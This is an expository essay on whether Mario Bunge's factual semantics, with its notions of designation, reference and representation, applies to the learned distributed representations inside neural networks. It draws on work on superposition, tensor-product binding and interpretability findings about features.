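# Whether factual semantics, with its notions of designation and representation, applies to learned distributed representations

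## What factual semantics says and what it takes for granted

Factual semantics is a theory of meaning for the empirical sciences. It describes how the signs and ideas of a science relate to the real things that science studies. The physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge developed it around 1970 and devoted the first two volumes of his *Treatise on Basic Philosophy* to it. The *Treatise* (1974) describes semantics as the field centrally concerned with meaning and truth, and Bunge wanted a version of it that scientists could use. *A program for the semantics of science* (Bunge, 1972) lists some of the disputes scientists have over what their own theories are about, such as whether relativity and quantum theory deal with observers, whether population genetics refers to populations as wholes, and whether psychology is really about the brain. Bunge thought a semantics of science should help settle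 such disputes.

Neural networks raise a similar dispute. When a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, processes the word "Paris", there are four things to distinguish: the word, the concept of Paris, the city, and the activity inside the network, which consists of thousands of numerical values. French and Japanese speakers can share the concept although they write the word differently. Bunge's theory covers the word, the concept and the city, and the question here is whether it also covers the activity. Machine-learning researchers call such activity a "learned representation", but they use the phrase for any pattern that training produces, so calling a pattern a representation does not establish whether it represents anything in Bunge's sense.

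It helps to distinguish three questions, because an answer to one need not answer the others. The first is what the word "Paris" means when the model prints it. The second is what the model's internal activity is about, if it is about anything. The third is what a researcher means by "Paris" when using it to label a pattern in that activity.

### Signs, constructs and things

In this scheme, a sign is a physical item such as a string of ink marks. A construct is a concept, proposition or theory, considered separately from any particular wording or thinker. A thing is a concrete object with properties, such as a city, an electron or a brain. Szała (1988), in *Faktualne znaczenie konstruktów teoretycznych*, reconstructs the theory from Bunge's books and applies the same distinction to whole sentences. A sentence is a physical object, a proposition is a conceptual one, and an utterance is partly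 physical and partly psychological. On this account, only constructs have meaning of their own, and ink marks get meaning indirectly by designating constructs.

Four relations connect these items.

| Relation | From | To | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | a sign | a construct | the word "Paris" and the concept of Paris; the letter Q and a mathematical function |
| Reference | a construct | the things it is about | the concept of Paris and the city; the function Q and charged particles |
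| Denotation | a sign | a thing, by way of the construct | the word "Paris" and the city |
| Representation | a construct | an aspect of the world | the function Q and the property of electric charge |

The symbols of a science thus need interpreting in two steps. According to Bunge's *Interpretation* (1974), a chapter of his second volume on semantics, symbols designate mathematical concepts, and some of those concepts represent aspects of the world. Szała reports that rules of designation are conventions, whereas the rules that identify a theory's referents, and the "semantic assumptions" that state how a construct represents a property, are hypotheses. A physicist cannot be mistaken in deciding that the letter Q will designate a certain function, but can be mistaken in supposing that this function represents electric charge.

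### Meaning as sense together with reference

Bunge defines the meaning of a construct as an ordered pair. If c is a construct, S(c) its sense and R(c) its reference class, then

M(c) = ⟨S(c), R(c)⟩.

The reference class is a set of objects. For a predicate, it contains every object that the predicate can take as an argument. If P is defined on the product A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ, then R(P) is the union A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ. The predicate "is the capital of" takes a city and a country, so its reference class contains cities and countries. A simple proposition refers to the arguments of its predicate, so "Paris is the capital of France" refers to Paris and France. A compound proposition refers to everything its parts refer to, and a proposition with "all" or "some" has the same reference class as the predicate inside it.

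Reference does not depend on truth. "Paris is the capital of Italy" is false but still refers to Paris and Italy, and "Paris is not the capital of France" refers to the same two objects as the sentence it denies. Before adopting this view, according to Szała, Bunge had in the 1960s paired the content of a concept with its extension, the set of objects of which the concept is true. But finding the extension of a physical concept means finding out what is true, which requires measurement, and nobody can design the measurement without first knowing what the concept means. Extension therefore cannot be part of meaning. Reference can take its place because it does not depend on what is true.

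Nor would reference do by itself. In the classical mechanics of particles, mass and length apply to exactly the same objects, and no physicist thinks that "mass" and "length" mean the same. Sense supplies the difference. Inside a theory that is closed under deduction, call it K, the sense of a proposition x consists of everything in K that entails x together with everything in K that x entails:

S(x) = {y in K : y ⊢ x} ∪ {y in K : x ⊢ y}.

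Bunge calls the first set the purport of x and the second its import, or its logical ancestry and progeny. For concepts outside an organised theory, he uses a looser notion, intension. The intension of "P and Q" is the union of the intensions of P and Q, and the intension of "not P" is the complement of the intension of P. A contradiction, "P and not P", therefore has everything in its intension, and the corresponding tautology has nothing, which agrees with the old view that tautologies are empty.

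Because sense depends on entailments, a change in a theory's laws changes the meanings of its terms. Length, for example, has a different sense in relativistic kinematics than in classical kinematics. Philosophers such as Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend took such changes to show that rival theories cannot be compared at all. On Bunge's account, two theories can be compared if their reference classes overlap, because they can then ascribe different properties to the same objects, and one can ask which does so more adequately.

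### The example of electric charge

Electric charge shows how the pieces fit. Ascárate (2021), in *The Ontology and Semantics of Quantum Theory for Quantum Gravity*, starts with pure mathematics: a set P and a function Q that assigns a real number to each member of P. The function is additive, so that the number for two members joined together equals the sum of their separate numbers. Nothing so far is physics. The same mathematics would suit any additive quantity that can take positive and negative values. Physics begins when a theorist adds an interpretation map, φ, which connects items of the formalism with items in the world:

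- φ(P) = particles;
- φ(Q(x)) = the electric charge of x, for each x in P.

With the map in place, Q refers to particles and represents one of their properties, their charge. It does not refer to numbers, although its values are numbers, or to the electrometers people use to find those values. Szała notes that a full treatment would add a system of units as a further argument of the function, since the number changes with the unit. The factual referents would stay the same, because a unit is a convention and has no charge.

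The map gives only part of the meaning of Q, which also depends on the laws in which Q occurs, such as the law that bodies with charges of the same sign repel each other and bodies with charges of opposite sign attract each other. Ascárate treats mass in the same way. Under the map, M(x) is the inertia of particle x, and the equations of motion, in which M multiplies acceleration, contribute the sense.

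When two sciences use the same formalism, the map determines what it describes. A field that satisfies Laplace's equation may be a gravitational potential or an electrostatic one, and studying the equation further won't show which. This idea also appears outside the work of Bunge's followers. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (2019) defines an interpretation as a set of structure-preserving partial maps from a theory to a domain in the world, and notes that one theory can describe different domains under different maps. The maps are partial because some terms of the theory may have no referent.

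Logic has another use of "interpretation" that is easily confused with this one. In model theory, one interprets a formal system by assigning sets and relations to its symbols, and a formula is true in the resulting structure if the structure satisfies it. Bunge (1974), in *Truth*, endorsed this theory, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, as an account of formal truth. He remarked that it does not involve comparing claims with facts, because checking a mathematical claim is purely conceptual. A factual interpretation instead relates symbols to things that are not constructs, such as particles. Further axioms can define the referent of a mathematical term, but one can only point out or mention a particle and then describe it in part.

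### Litmus paper, and why a measurement is not a meaning

Litmus paper turns red when dipped in vinegar, and the colour change measures acidity. According to Ascárate, it would be wrong to say that the colour change *is* acidity, or that the word "acidity" means the colour change, because acidity is a property of the liquid and the colour is a property of the paper.

The example relies on a distinction between two kinds of map. A semantic map connects a construct with an objective property, while a pragmatic map connects it with the results of certain laboratory operations. Under operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means nothing beyond the procedures for measuring it, pragmatic maps determine what a theory is about. Ascárate would reserve them for the later stage of testing, and uses mass to show why. When a test particle of mass M interacts with a standard particle whose mass is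 1 by convention, the forces on the two are equal in size, so M·a = 1·a₀, where a and a₀ are their respective accelerations, and hence M = a₀/a. Ernst Mach offered this ratio as an account of what mass is. Ascárate holds that it is one of several ways to find a value for mass, and that all of them are justified because mass already means inertia. If each procedure fixed its own meaning, it would be hard to see why different procedures should count as measuring the same thing.

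He infers from this that a theory's variables show what the theory refers to. If an interpretation adds an item with no mathematical counterpart in the theory, he calls the item a "ghost" and says it should be removed. In standard quantum mechanics, the matrix that represents a particle's spin along an axis is the same whether the particle is free or moves through a field. It contains no variable for an apparatus or observer, so by his rule it refers only to the particle, although some textbooks interpret it in terms of measurement results.

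The rule assumes that the formalism shows everything the theory is about, which some dispute. *Schematizing the Observer and the Epistemic Content of Theories* (2019) objects to any semantics that lets ontology alone fix meaning and that sharply separates what the formalism captures from whatever else physicists know. Its example is hydrostatic pressure, which becomes undefined when a fluid comes close enough to turbulence. The equations become inaccurate well before that. On this view, knowing what "hydrostatic pressure" means includes knowing where both breakdowns occur, which physicists learn from practice with fluids and instruments. The paper takes designation to be the fundamental relation in the semantics it criticizes, but it uses the word for a direct tie between terms and the world, which is closer to Bunge's reference than to his designation.

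Part of this complaint concerns the usual view that a theory represents a system only if all the theory's propositions are at least approximately true of the system. That part does not affect Bunge's notion of reference, since for him a construct can refer to a fluid and be false of it. The other part does affect his doctrine, at least in Ascárate's version, in which formulating a theory has nothing to do with laboratories. Even if litmus does not define acidity, the meaning of "acidity" may depend partly on the conditions under which chemists can apply the concept.

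### Seven presuppositions

The scheme rests on assumptions that its users mostly state in passing. It is useful to have them in one place, with numbers.

1. Real things exist, and they exist whether or not anyone thinks about them.
2. Signs differ from constructs. The same construct can have many signs, and a mark on paper is not a concept.
3. Signs designate constructs by convention.
4. Constructs refer to things.
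5. A theory, through its models, represents some aspect of the world.
6. Representation is partial, and it can be more or less true.
7. Someone lays down the interpretation map.

The first is a philosophical commitment that its defenders do not claim to have proved. Romero (2013), in *The ontology of General Relativity*, calls it the most basic assumption of science and declines to discuss it further. The scheme may need less. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* points out that realists and constructive empiricists (who hold that science aims only at being right about what we can observe) can agree on what a theory says the world is like while disagreeing about whether to believe it. On that view, people who doubt that electrons exist could still accept the scheme's relations.

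The second and third belong together, because a convention can connect a word to a concept only if the two are distinct. The third also makes translation straightforward in principle, since two signs are synonymous when they designate the same construct.

The fourth presupposition raises a difficulty within the school. Ascárate describes the reference class of a construct as a set of things, but elsewhere says that a theory's referents need not exist. Classical mechanics is about classical particles, and if quantum mechanics is right, there are none. He concludes that classical mechanics is then false, which is different from having been about nothing. This seems right, but it requires "things" in the fourth presupposition to include those a theory supposes to exist as well as those that do. Szała's version of the reference function allows this, since its values can be objects of any kind.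 The point matters because a semantics should be able to distinguish a construct with mistaken content from an item with no content at all.

Romero gives a condition for the fifth. An interpreted theory yields statements about states of affairs. If a state of affairs can validate such a statement, and the statement meets the theory's conditions for truth, then the theory, or more exactly one of its models, represents some aspect of the world. The condition refers to models because a model may represent much of the world and still have features that correspond to nothing. For example, general relativity has models with singularities, points at which the description breaks down, and Romero argues that these are defects of certain solutions of the equations, not objects in space.

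That is one way representation can be partial, as stated in the sixth presupposition. It is also partial when physicists borrow a large piece of mathematics and interpret only some of it, or when a function matches a property only approximately. Romero (2018), in *Philosophical Semantics*, denies that a whole theory has a truth value but allows that one theory can be truer than another. Even sympathisers disagree about how to explain "truer". *Truth and Relevancy*, for example, reviews Bunge's own theory of factual truth, discusses problems in it and proposes to supplement it with a theory of relevance.

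Nobody in this literature argues for the seventh condition, probably because it is so obviously met in physics. Theorists write the map down, or could if a colleague pressed them. The map may turn out to be wrong, but it is always somebody's hypothesis. In the *Treatise*, Bunge also describes a different situation, in which an empirical kind of semantics studies a community of speakers and tries to uncover the interpretation code in their language. That code exists before the linguist studies it, but it still belongs to the speakers.

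### Semantic axioms in physics

The best evidence that working theories rely on such a semantics comes from attempts to axiomatize them, which means listing basic statements from which the rest of the theory follows. Romero distinguishes mathematical axioms, which introduce the formal structures, physical axioms, which state the laws, usually as differential equations, and semantic axioms, which relate the structures to physical entities. The meanings that semantic axioms assign pass by deduction to the theorems. In his outline of a theory of space-time, the mathematical axioms introduce a four-dimensional manifold E with a metric, and a semantic axiom specifies that the elements of E represent physical events. Without that axiom, the theory would be pure geometry. Romero insists that the manifold is a construct that represents space-time and is not space-time itself.

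In *Axiomatic Foundations of Nonrelativistic Quantum Mechanics*, Perez Bergliaffa, Vucetich and Romero (1993) axiomatize the quantum theory of a single particle with spin. They first list what the theory presupposes. Formal semantics, for which they cite Bunge's two volumes of 1974, comes second, after ordinary two-valued logic and before mathematical analysis and probability theory. Of the 42 axioms that follow, 17 are marked "SA" for semantic axiom. Axioms 36 to 38 describe an operator, a mathematical object that acts on the states of the system: it commutes with all the other operators, its possible values are discrete real numbers, and it generates a certain group of transformations. The authors state only in axiom 39, a semantic axiom, that those values represent the charge of the particle. Without axiom 39, the operator would still be well defined, but there would be no reason to call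 it charge.

These axioms use terms more loosely than the definitions above. One says that a function "designates" a property of a system, where Bunge's scheme would have "represents". A more important limit is that the axiomatization assumes its semantics and so cannot prove it. Experiments that confirm quantum mechanics do not single out Bunge's theory of reference either, since physicists who read the formalism as a set of rules about measurements make the same predictions. The paper defends its version on grounds of clarity. It says that the standard axiomatization by John von Neumann contains predicates with no link to the theory's primitive terms, and that semantic axioms prevent mistakes about what the symbols refer to. The axiomatization therefore shows that one can state the interpretation of a mature theory completely and in advance, but not that meaning has to arise in that way.

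### Networks: the least one needs to know

An artificial neural network is a program that transforms lists of numbers in stages. Its smallest working part, the unit, multiplies each number it receives from other units by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Its output is a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Large models have billions of weights. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A language model also has components that bring in numbers computed for earlier words in the text.

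Programmers choose the architecture (how many layers, how they connect), but the weights start out random and are set by training through error correction. The program receives a stretch of text, say "The capital of France is", and computes a probability for every word that might come next. A formula then computes the error, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually followed. If "Paris" got a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9, and if it got 0.9, the error is about 0.1. The formula has a term for the word "Paris" but none for the city. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually add later phases of training that reward whole answers and adjust the weights in the same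 general way.

When the trained network processes a word, the units of each layer take on definite values, and the resulting pattern is an internal state of the network. Researchers record this state as a list of numbers, the activation vector, which may have several thousand entries. In Bunge's terms, the vector and the state are different items. The vector is the researcher's construct, and it represents a physical condition of the hardware roughly as Q represents charge. How well the vector describes that condition has no bearing on whether the condition in turn represents Paris.

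Researchers study internal states mainly with two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a property off an activation vector. For example, researchers can collect the vectors that many city names produce, label which cities are capitals, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. If the formula also works on names it was not fitted to, then information about being a capital is recoverable from the state. Like litmus paper, the probe is only an indicator, and its success does not establish what the state means. It also does not show whether the network uses the information. To test that, researchers intervene by changing an internal state while the program is running and observing the output. They might run the model on "Paris is the capital of", replace the vector at the word "Paris" with the vector that "Rome" produced in another run, and see whether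 "Italy" becomes more probable than "France".

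## How learned distributed representations differ from symbols

The vector that a model produces at the word "Paris" can serve as a sign for the city in Bunge's scheme only if it has the features that the scheme requires of signs. Bunge's examples of signs, such as the letter Q for a charge function, are written symbols, which have several convenient features that the states of a trained network may lack.

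### What makes something a symbol

In this section, a symbol is a sign that meets four conditions. Its tokens are discrete, so a mark either is a letter Q or is not, and small differences in the ink don't affect which letter it is. Its shape is arbitrary, so physicists could just as well have used Z for charge. Someone has stipulated its reading, and others can look it up. Finally, it can recur in longer expressions and contribute the same thing to each, as "Paris" does in "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is larger than Lyon".

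A database record meets all four. Lukyanenko, Storey and Pastor (2022), in the collection *Metascientific Ontology*, describe a car dealership that keeps its stock list as binary patterns on a hard drive. Suppose one record reads 4127, 03, A, for stock number, colour and status. The physical condition of the disk varies slightly from place to place, but the drive reads every spot as 0 or 1. The programmers could use 17 for blue instead of 03 if they changed it everywhere. They document that 03 means blue and A means that the car is for sale. The code 03 appears in the record of every blue car.

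Bunge's relations apply straightforwardly to such a record. The code 03 designates the concept blue, and the number 4127 denotes a particular car by way of the concept of that car. If a salesman sold the car this morning and forgot to update the file, the proposition that the record designates is false, but it still refers to the same car. Lukyanenko and his co-authors point out that the patterns must also follow an accurate model of the dealership. The codes are conventions, like the choice of the letter Q, but the model can be wrong. If the designer assumed that every car has exactly one colour, the staff could not record a two-tone car correctly, however carefully they filled in the fields.

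Programmers overlook the stipulated reading more easily than the other three conditions. Rapaport (2013), in *Meinongian Semantics and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses semantic networks, which are diagrams of labelled nodes and arrows that programs use to store information. In one of them, arrows run from Tweety to "canary", from Opus to "penguin", and from both kinds to "bird". The diagram alone does not settle whether a node stands for an individual or a class, or whether Opus the penguin inherits the ability to fly from "bird", though most readers think they understand it at once. Rapaport argues that until somebody states a semantics, the diagram is an arbitrary notation that people are liable to misread. SNePS, the system he discusses most, has a strict rule that matches nodes and concepts one to one. To store the information that a person named John is rich, it uses a single node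 for him in three propositions: that he has the name John, that he is a person, and that he is rich.

### The Bunge-Wand-Weber approach

Information systems research has used Bunge's philosophy heavily, so it is a good example of how the scheme works when people design the signs. From 1988 on, Yair Wand and Ron Weber drew on the two ontology volumes of Bunge's *Treatise* to give database designers a general account of what there is to describe. Researchers call the result the Bunge-Wand-Weber ontology. In his introduction to *Metascientific Epistemology* (2024), François Maurice reports that it has been widely used for nearly four decades.

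According to Lukyanenko and colleagues, the approach holds that the world consists of things that have properties. People have no direct access to these properties and instead ascribe attributes to things. An attribute may or may not correspond to a property. Other categories, such as state, event, law and system, cover how things change and combine. An analyst using the approach asks what sort of item in the world each element of a proposed design stands for.

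Wand and Weber turned this question into a test, which they call ontological expressiveness. The analyst matches the symbols of a modelling language, such as its boxes and arrows, with the categories of the ontology. Ideally the match is one-to-one. If the same kind of box can stand for a thing or an event, the language has a fault, because a reader cannot tell from the diagram which the designer meant. It is also a fault if two symbols share a category, or if any symbol or category has no match.

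Some critics find the approach too narrowly physical and say it neglects social and psychological matters. Lukyanenko and his co-authors would replace it with an ontology from Bunge's later writings that treats systems, rather than things, as basic. These criticisms concern which categories belong on the list. Nobody in the debate questions that a designer assigns the symbols to the categories or that an analyst can pick out the symbols one at a time, but both assumptions are open to question in a trained network.

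### Distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, begin with the most straightforward way to represent entities in a network, a local representation, which gives each entity its own unit. It is easy to understand because the physical network mirrors the knowledge it contains, and they think this is why many people assume it is best. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. Both parts of this definition are necessary. If a programmer set aside ten units for Paris and ten others for Rome, each entity would occupy many units, but each group of ten would behave like a single large unit.

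Researchers have used "distributed" to mean different things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain the ambiguity in *Toy Models of Superposition* with sixteen items: four shapes, each in four colours. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each item. A second code uses eight units, four for the shapes and four for the colours, and represents the red triangle by switching on the units for "red" and "triangle". A third numbers the items in binary and needs only four units, since 2⁴ = 16. Researchers have called both the second and third codes distributed.

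The eight-unit and four-unit codes give semantics quite different things to interpret. The eight-unit code is distributed with respect to the items but local with respect to the colours, because "red" has its own unit, which recurs in every red item much as a word would. In the four-unit code, the red triangle might be 0110 and the red square 1001. These patterns share no active unit, so the colour red has no code of its own. Whether a code is distributed therefore depends on which contents one has in mind.

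The philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to find one property common to the various uses of the term "distributed representation". His thesis, *Distributed Representation*, identifies this property as semantic superposition, in which the same resources represent many contents at once. *Distributed vs. local representation* uses connection weights as a standard example, because one set of weights in an ordinary network encodes many associations between inputs and outputs. If a programmer trains a small network to give the capital of each of a hundred countries, usually no single weight holds the answer for France, and changing one weight may slightly shift dozens of answers.

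In 1991 van Gelder was confident that this definition excludes many ordinary kinds of representation and still covers nearly all the recognised cases of distribution, including those from optics. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a chapter in an open textbook, quotes his claim and objects that the definition does not always separate neural networks from classical symbol systems, for instance when a model represents concepts as collections of smaller features. The objection seems fair, but a designed symbol system can also be distributed, so the objection counts more against using distribution to identify neural networks than against the definition itself.

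Van Gelder uses "superposition" more broadly than machine-learning researchers now do. Suppose a network with two units encodes one feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another along (0.8, −0.6). Both units help encode both features, so van Gelder would call the code superposed. But the directions are at right angles, so one can read off either feature without interference from the other. Elhage and colleagues would say the code has no superposition, because it has no more features than dimensions. From here on, "superposition" has their narrower meaning.

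### Whether such codes have parts

Bunge's theory requires propositions to have parts, because a simple proposition gets its reference class from the arguments of its predicate. Parts are also central to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's (1988) attack on neural networks as models of the mind, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They start by observing that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts have parts in the way that sentences do, this is to be expected, since both thoughts use the same parts and the same construction. A network that gives each whole proposition its own unit doesn't explain it, because training could produce a unit for one proposition and none for the other.

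Spreading a proposition over many units does not by itself preserve the proposition's structure. For example, a network that stores a proposition by adding up the patterns for its words produces the same total for "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Paris". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without real constituents cannot explain why the ability to think one of these propositions comes with the ability to think the other, while a network with real constituents merely implements the symbol systems that classical theorists already describe.

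Paul Smolensky (1988) thought a network could combine contents systematically without containing anything like words in a sentence. He proposed doing this with tensor products. The modeller chooses a vector for each role in a structure and for each filler, an item that can occupy a role. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a table of numbers. It then adds the tables for all the bindings to represent the whole structure.

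A small case shows how this keeps the order. Let the northern role be (0.6, 0.8) and the southern role (0.8, −0.6), and let Paris be (1, 2) and Rome (3, 1). For "Paris is north of Rome":

- Paris in the northern role gives the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6);
- Rome in the southern role gives the rows (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6);
- the sum has the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1).

If the cities trade places, the sum has the rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), so the two propositions have different codes. To find which city is in the north in the original proposition, we take the dot product of each row of its sum with the northern role vector. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and (1, 2) is the vector for Paris. The recovery is exact because the role vectors have length one and are at right angles.

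It is unclear whether Paris is a part of the sum, since Rome also contributed to each of the four numbers. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised this problem in 1990. Writing down a sentence requires writing down its words, but the network can hold the sum without holding the vector (1, 2) anywhere. They concluded that constituents that do not actually occur cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain what the network does. Van Gelder gave a more favourable description in the same year. He called a code *functionally* compositional if there are general and reliable procedures for building the compound from its parts and for recovering the parts, whether or not the compound contains them. His *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990) describes a wider disagreement between writers who take distribution to be a detail of implementation and those who, like him, see a fundamental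 break with symbols.

Functional compositionality would be enough for Bunge's rule about reference, because one could recover the fillers and then collect the things they refer to. But recovering the fillers requires the role vectors, which the table does not contain. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four numbers yield the fillers (3, 2) and (−1, 1), which are neither Paris nor Rome. In Smolensky's construction, the modeller's choice of roles determines which recovery is correct. If a trained network used something similar, the way its later layers process the table would have to determine this instead. The construction proves that a network could combine contents in this way, but it gives no evidence that training produces such networks.

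Smolensky also doubted that constituents stay the same from one compound to the next. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that stands for coffee as it occurs in a cup, including the shape the liquid takes there. The same subtraction with a can or a coffee tree leaves a different pattern. These remainders share a family resemblance. Such a constituent recurs but does not contribute exactly the same thing each time, so it meets the fourth condition on symbols only loosely.

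### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, often find single units that respond to several unrelated features of the input. One explanation is that networks encode more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues credit this hypothesis to earlier papers, but they gave the first clear demonstration of it in a small network, and most later work starts from their analysis.

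Their network receives a list of feature values x, most of which are zero, and compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx. It then estimates the original list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of the matrix W is the direction that encodes one feature. To read a feature from h, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, which measures how strongly h points that way.

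Without the constant b, the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle. Its corners are given by three vectors of length one at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5.

| Active features | State h | Readouts | After the zero threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
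| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the threshold removes the interference and the readout recovers the feature intact. When two are active, it recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and it recovers nothing. The table does not show that different inputs can also produce the same state. If features 1 and 2 are active at half strength, the state is (0.25, 0.43). If features 1 and 2 are active at full strength and feature 3 is active at half strength, the state is also (0.25, 0.43), so no readout could distinguish the two inputs.

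Such collisions matter less when the features are rarer. If each of the three is active one time in twenty, independently of the others, then about 95 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active half the time, only 43 per cent do. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on rarity when they trained networks with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When 80 per cent of the values were zero, it stored four features in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Storing extra features never helped networks without the threshold step.

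Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results, so there is little doubt about the findings for small networks. Elhage and colleagues were much less sure about large ones. They expected superposition to carry over but thought the neat polygons might be peculiar to their set-up. A more basic limitation for semantics is that this network came with an interpretation map, because the experimenters generated the data and decided in advance which entry of x was which feature. A language model comes with no such list. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of "feature" and provisionally adopt one on which a feature is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a single unit. They concede that this definition is slightly circular.

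In a later toy model with a thousand features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the more frequent features tend to be better represented. The lengths of the feature vectors clustered near 0 and 1, so most features were either represented or left out. The degree of superposition also changed with weight decay, a setting that controls how strongly training pushes weights towards zero. Engineers normally adjust this setting to improve performance, so they may change how many features share the available dimensions without having any view about what the features mean.

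### Features that are curves

A bigger change concerns the idea that each feature is a single direction, along which the activity can be stronger or weaker. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. Suppose lines can have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" fits, since a space and three letters bring the line to 46, but "aluminum" does not, since it would bring the line to 51. The model receives numbers that stand for chunks of text and cannot see the page, so it must somehow keep track of the characters to get this right.

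A linear probe recovered the character count almost perfectly from an early layer (R² = 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the count does not lie along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the internal states for each count from 1 to 150 and plotted the averages, the points formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of its variation took six dimensions. They explain the shape as a compromise, since a separate direction for every count would use too much room and one direction for all 150 would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

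The model uses the curve to predict line breaks. Deleting the six dimensions made these predictions worse but had little effect on the model's other predictions. Replacing the part of the state that encodes a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

This code can be described as a curve or as a set of features. Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary, a large set of features that a separate program extracts from a model's activity, and found ten that track the count. One is active when the count is between about 35 and 55, another between about 45 and 65, and the rest cover other ranges. At most counts, two features are active, and the ten reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. The researchers accept both descriptions and find the curve simpler when it is available. They warn that such a curve is hard to find without already knowing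 which quantity to look for, and they themselves first probed for quantities that the model does not encode cleanly.

Neither description yields symbols. If the signs are the ten features, no single sign stands for 42. Instead, the relative strength of two neighbouring features indicates roughly where the count lies. If the signs are points on the curve, nearby signs, such as those for 42 and 44, are not reliably distinct. Probes trained to identify the exact count were off by about five characters on average.

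Which state stands for which count is not arbitrary either. The dealership could swap its codes for blue and red without losing anything, but swapping the model's states for 42 and 90 would ruin the comparison that later layers make between the count and the line width. That comparison depends on nearby counts having nearby states. Only the code as a whole can be changed freely, as a symbol can. Elhage and colleagues explain for word vectors that one can transform an entire space of activity, compensate in the weights that read from it, and get a model with identical behaviour. In this respect the character count is more like the mercury in a thermometer than like a numeral, since the maker may choose any scale but higher temperatures have to go with longer columns.

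### Undesigned is not the same as distributed

Trained networks differ from databases in two ways. Their codes are often distributed, and nobody decided which pattern would go with which content. People often conflate these two properties, but a code can have either one without the other.

| | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | the dealership's code for blue; a node in SNePS | a tensor product whose roles and fillers a modeller chose |
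| **Undesigned** | a unit in a trained image classifier that responds to curves | the people in Hinton's family trees; the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The curve detectors come from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which, Elhage and colleagues report, many early units each respond to a single recognisable feature. Such a unit can be picked out individually, but nobody stipulated what it stands for. In the tensor product, by contrast, no single number stands for Paris, but the modeller's notes specify that (1, 2) does.

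The family trees network is an early example of representations that are both learned and distributed. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network to complete statements about who is related to whom in two families, one English and one Italian. The network had six units for encoding each person, and training determined what those units did. Some came to track nationality, generation or branch of the family, none of which was explicit in the input. Hinton's choices of how many units to use and which facts to train on affected the encoding, but they did not assign a meaning to any part of it.

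A code that nobody designed can still be orderly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two undesigned networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Both take the position of a pixel and compute its colour, so the activity of any unit over all positions can also be displayed as a picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed them fifteen images at a time, they chose the parents of the next generation, and the program varied the small networks behind the chosen images. Nobody planned the insides of these networks. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network's architecture in ordinary layers, filled it with random weights and trained it by error correction until its skull looked identical.

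The two networks had little in common internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The units in the trained network showed a patchwork, and the two halves of the image matched only at the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the image still looked like a skull. Varying weights in the trained network distorted the whole image. They call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because the network handles one regularity in several separate places, and *entangled*, because changes that should be independent interfere with each other.

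A defender of distributed codes could reply that single units may be the wrong place to look, because the trained network may have its own mouth feature along a direction that combines several units. Anticipating this, Kumar and colleagues redescribed the activity in terms of its principal components, the directions along which it varies most, and also shifted the weights in random directions. The trained network's skull still broke up, and the evolved network's skull still varied in sensible ways. The random shifts are the better evidence because they do not depend on any choice of directions, whereas features in superposition need not line up with the principal components.

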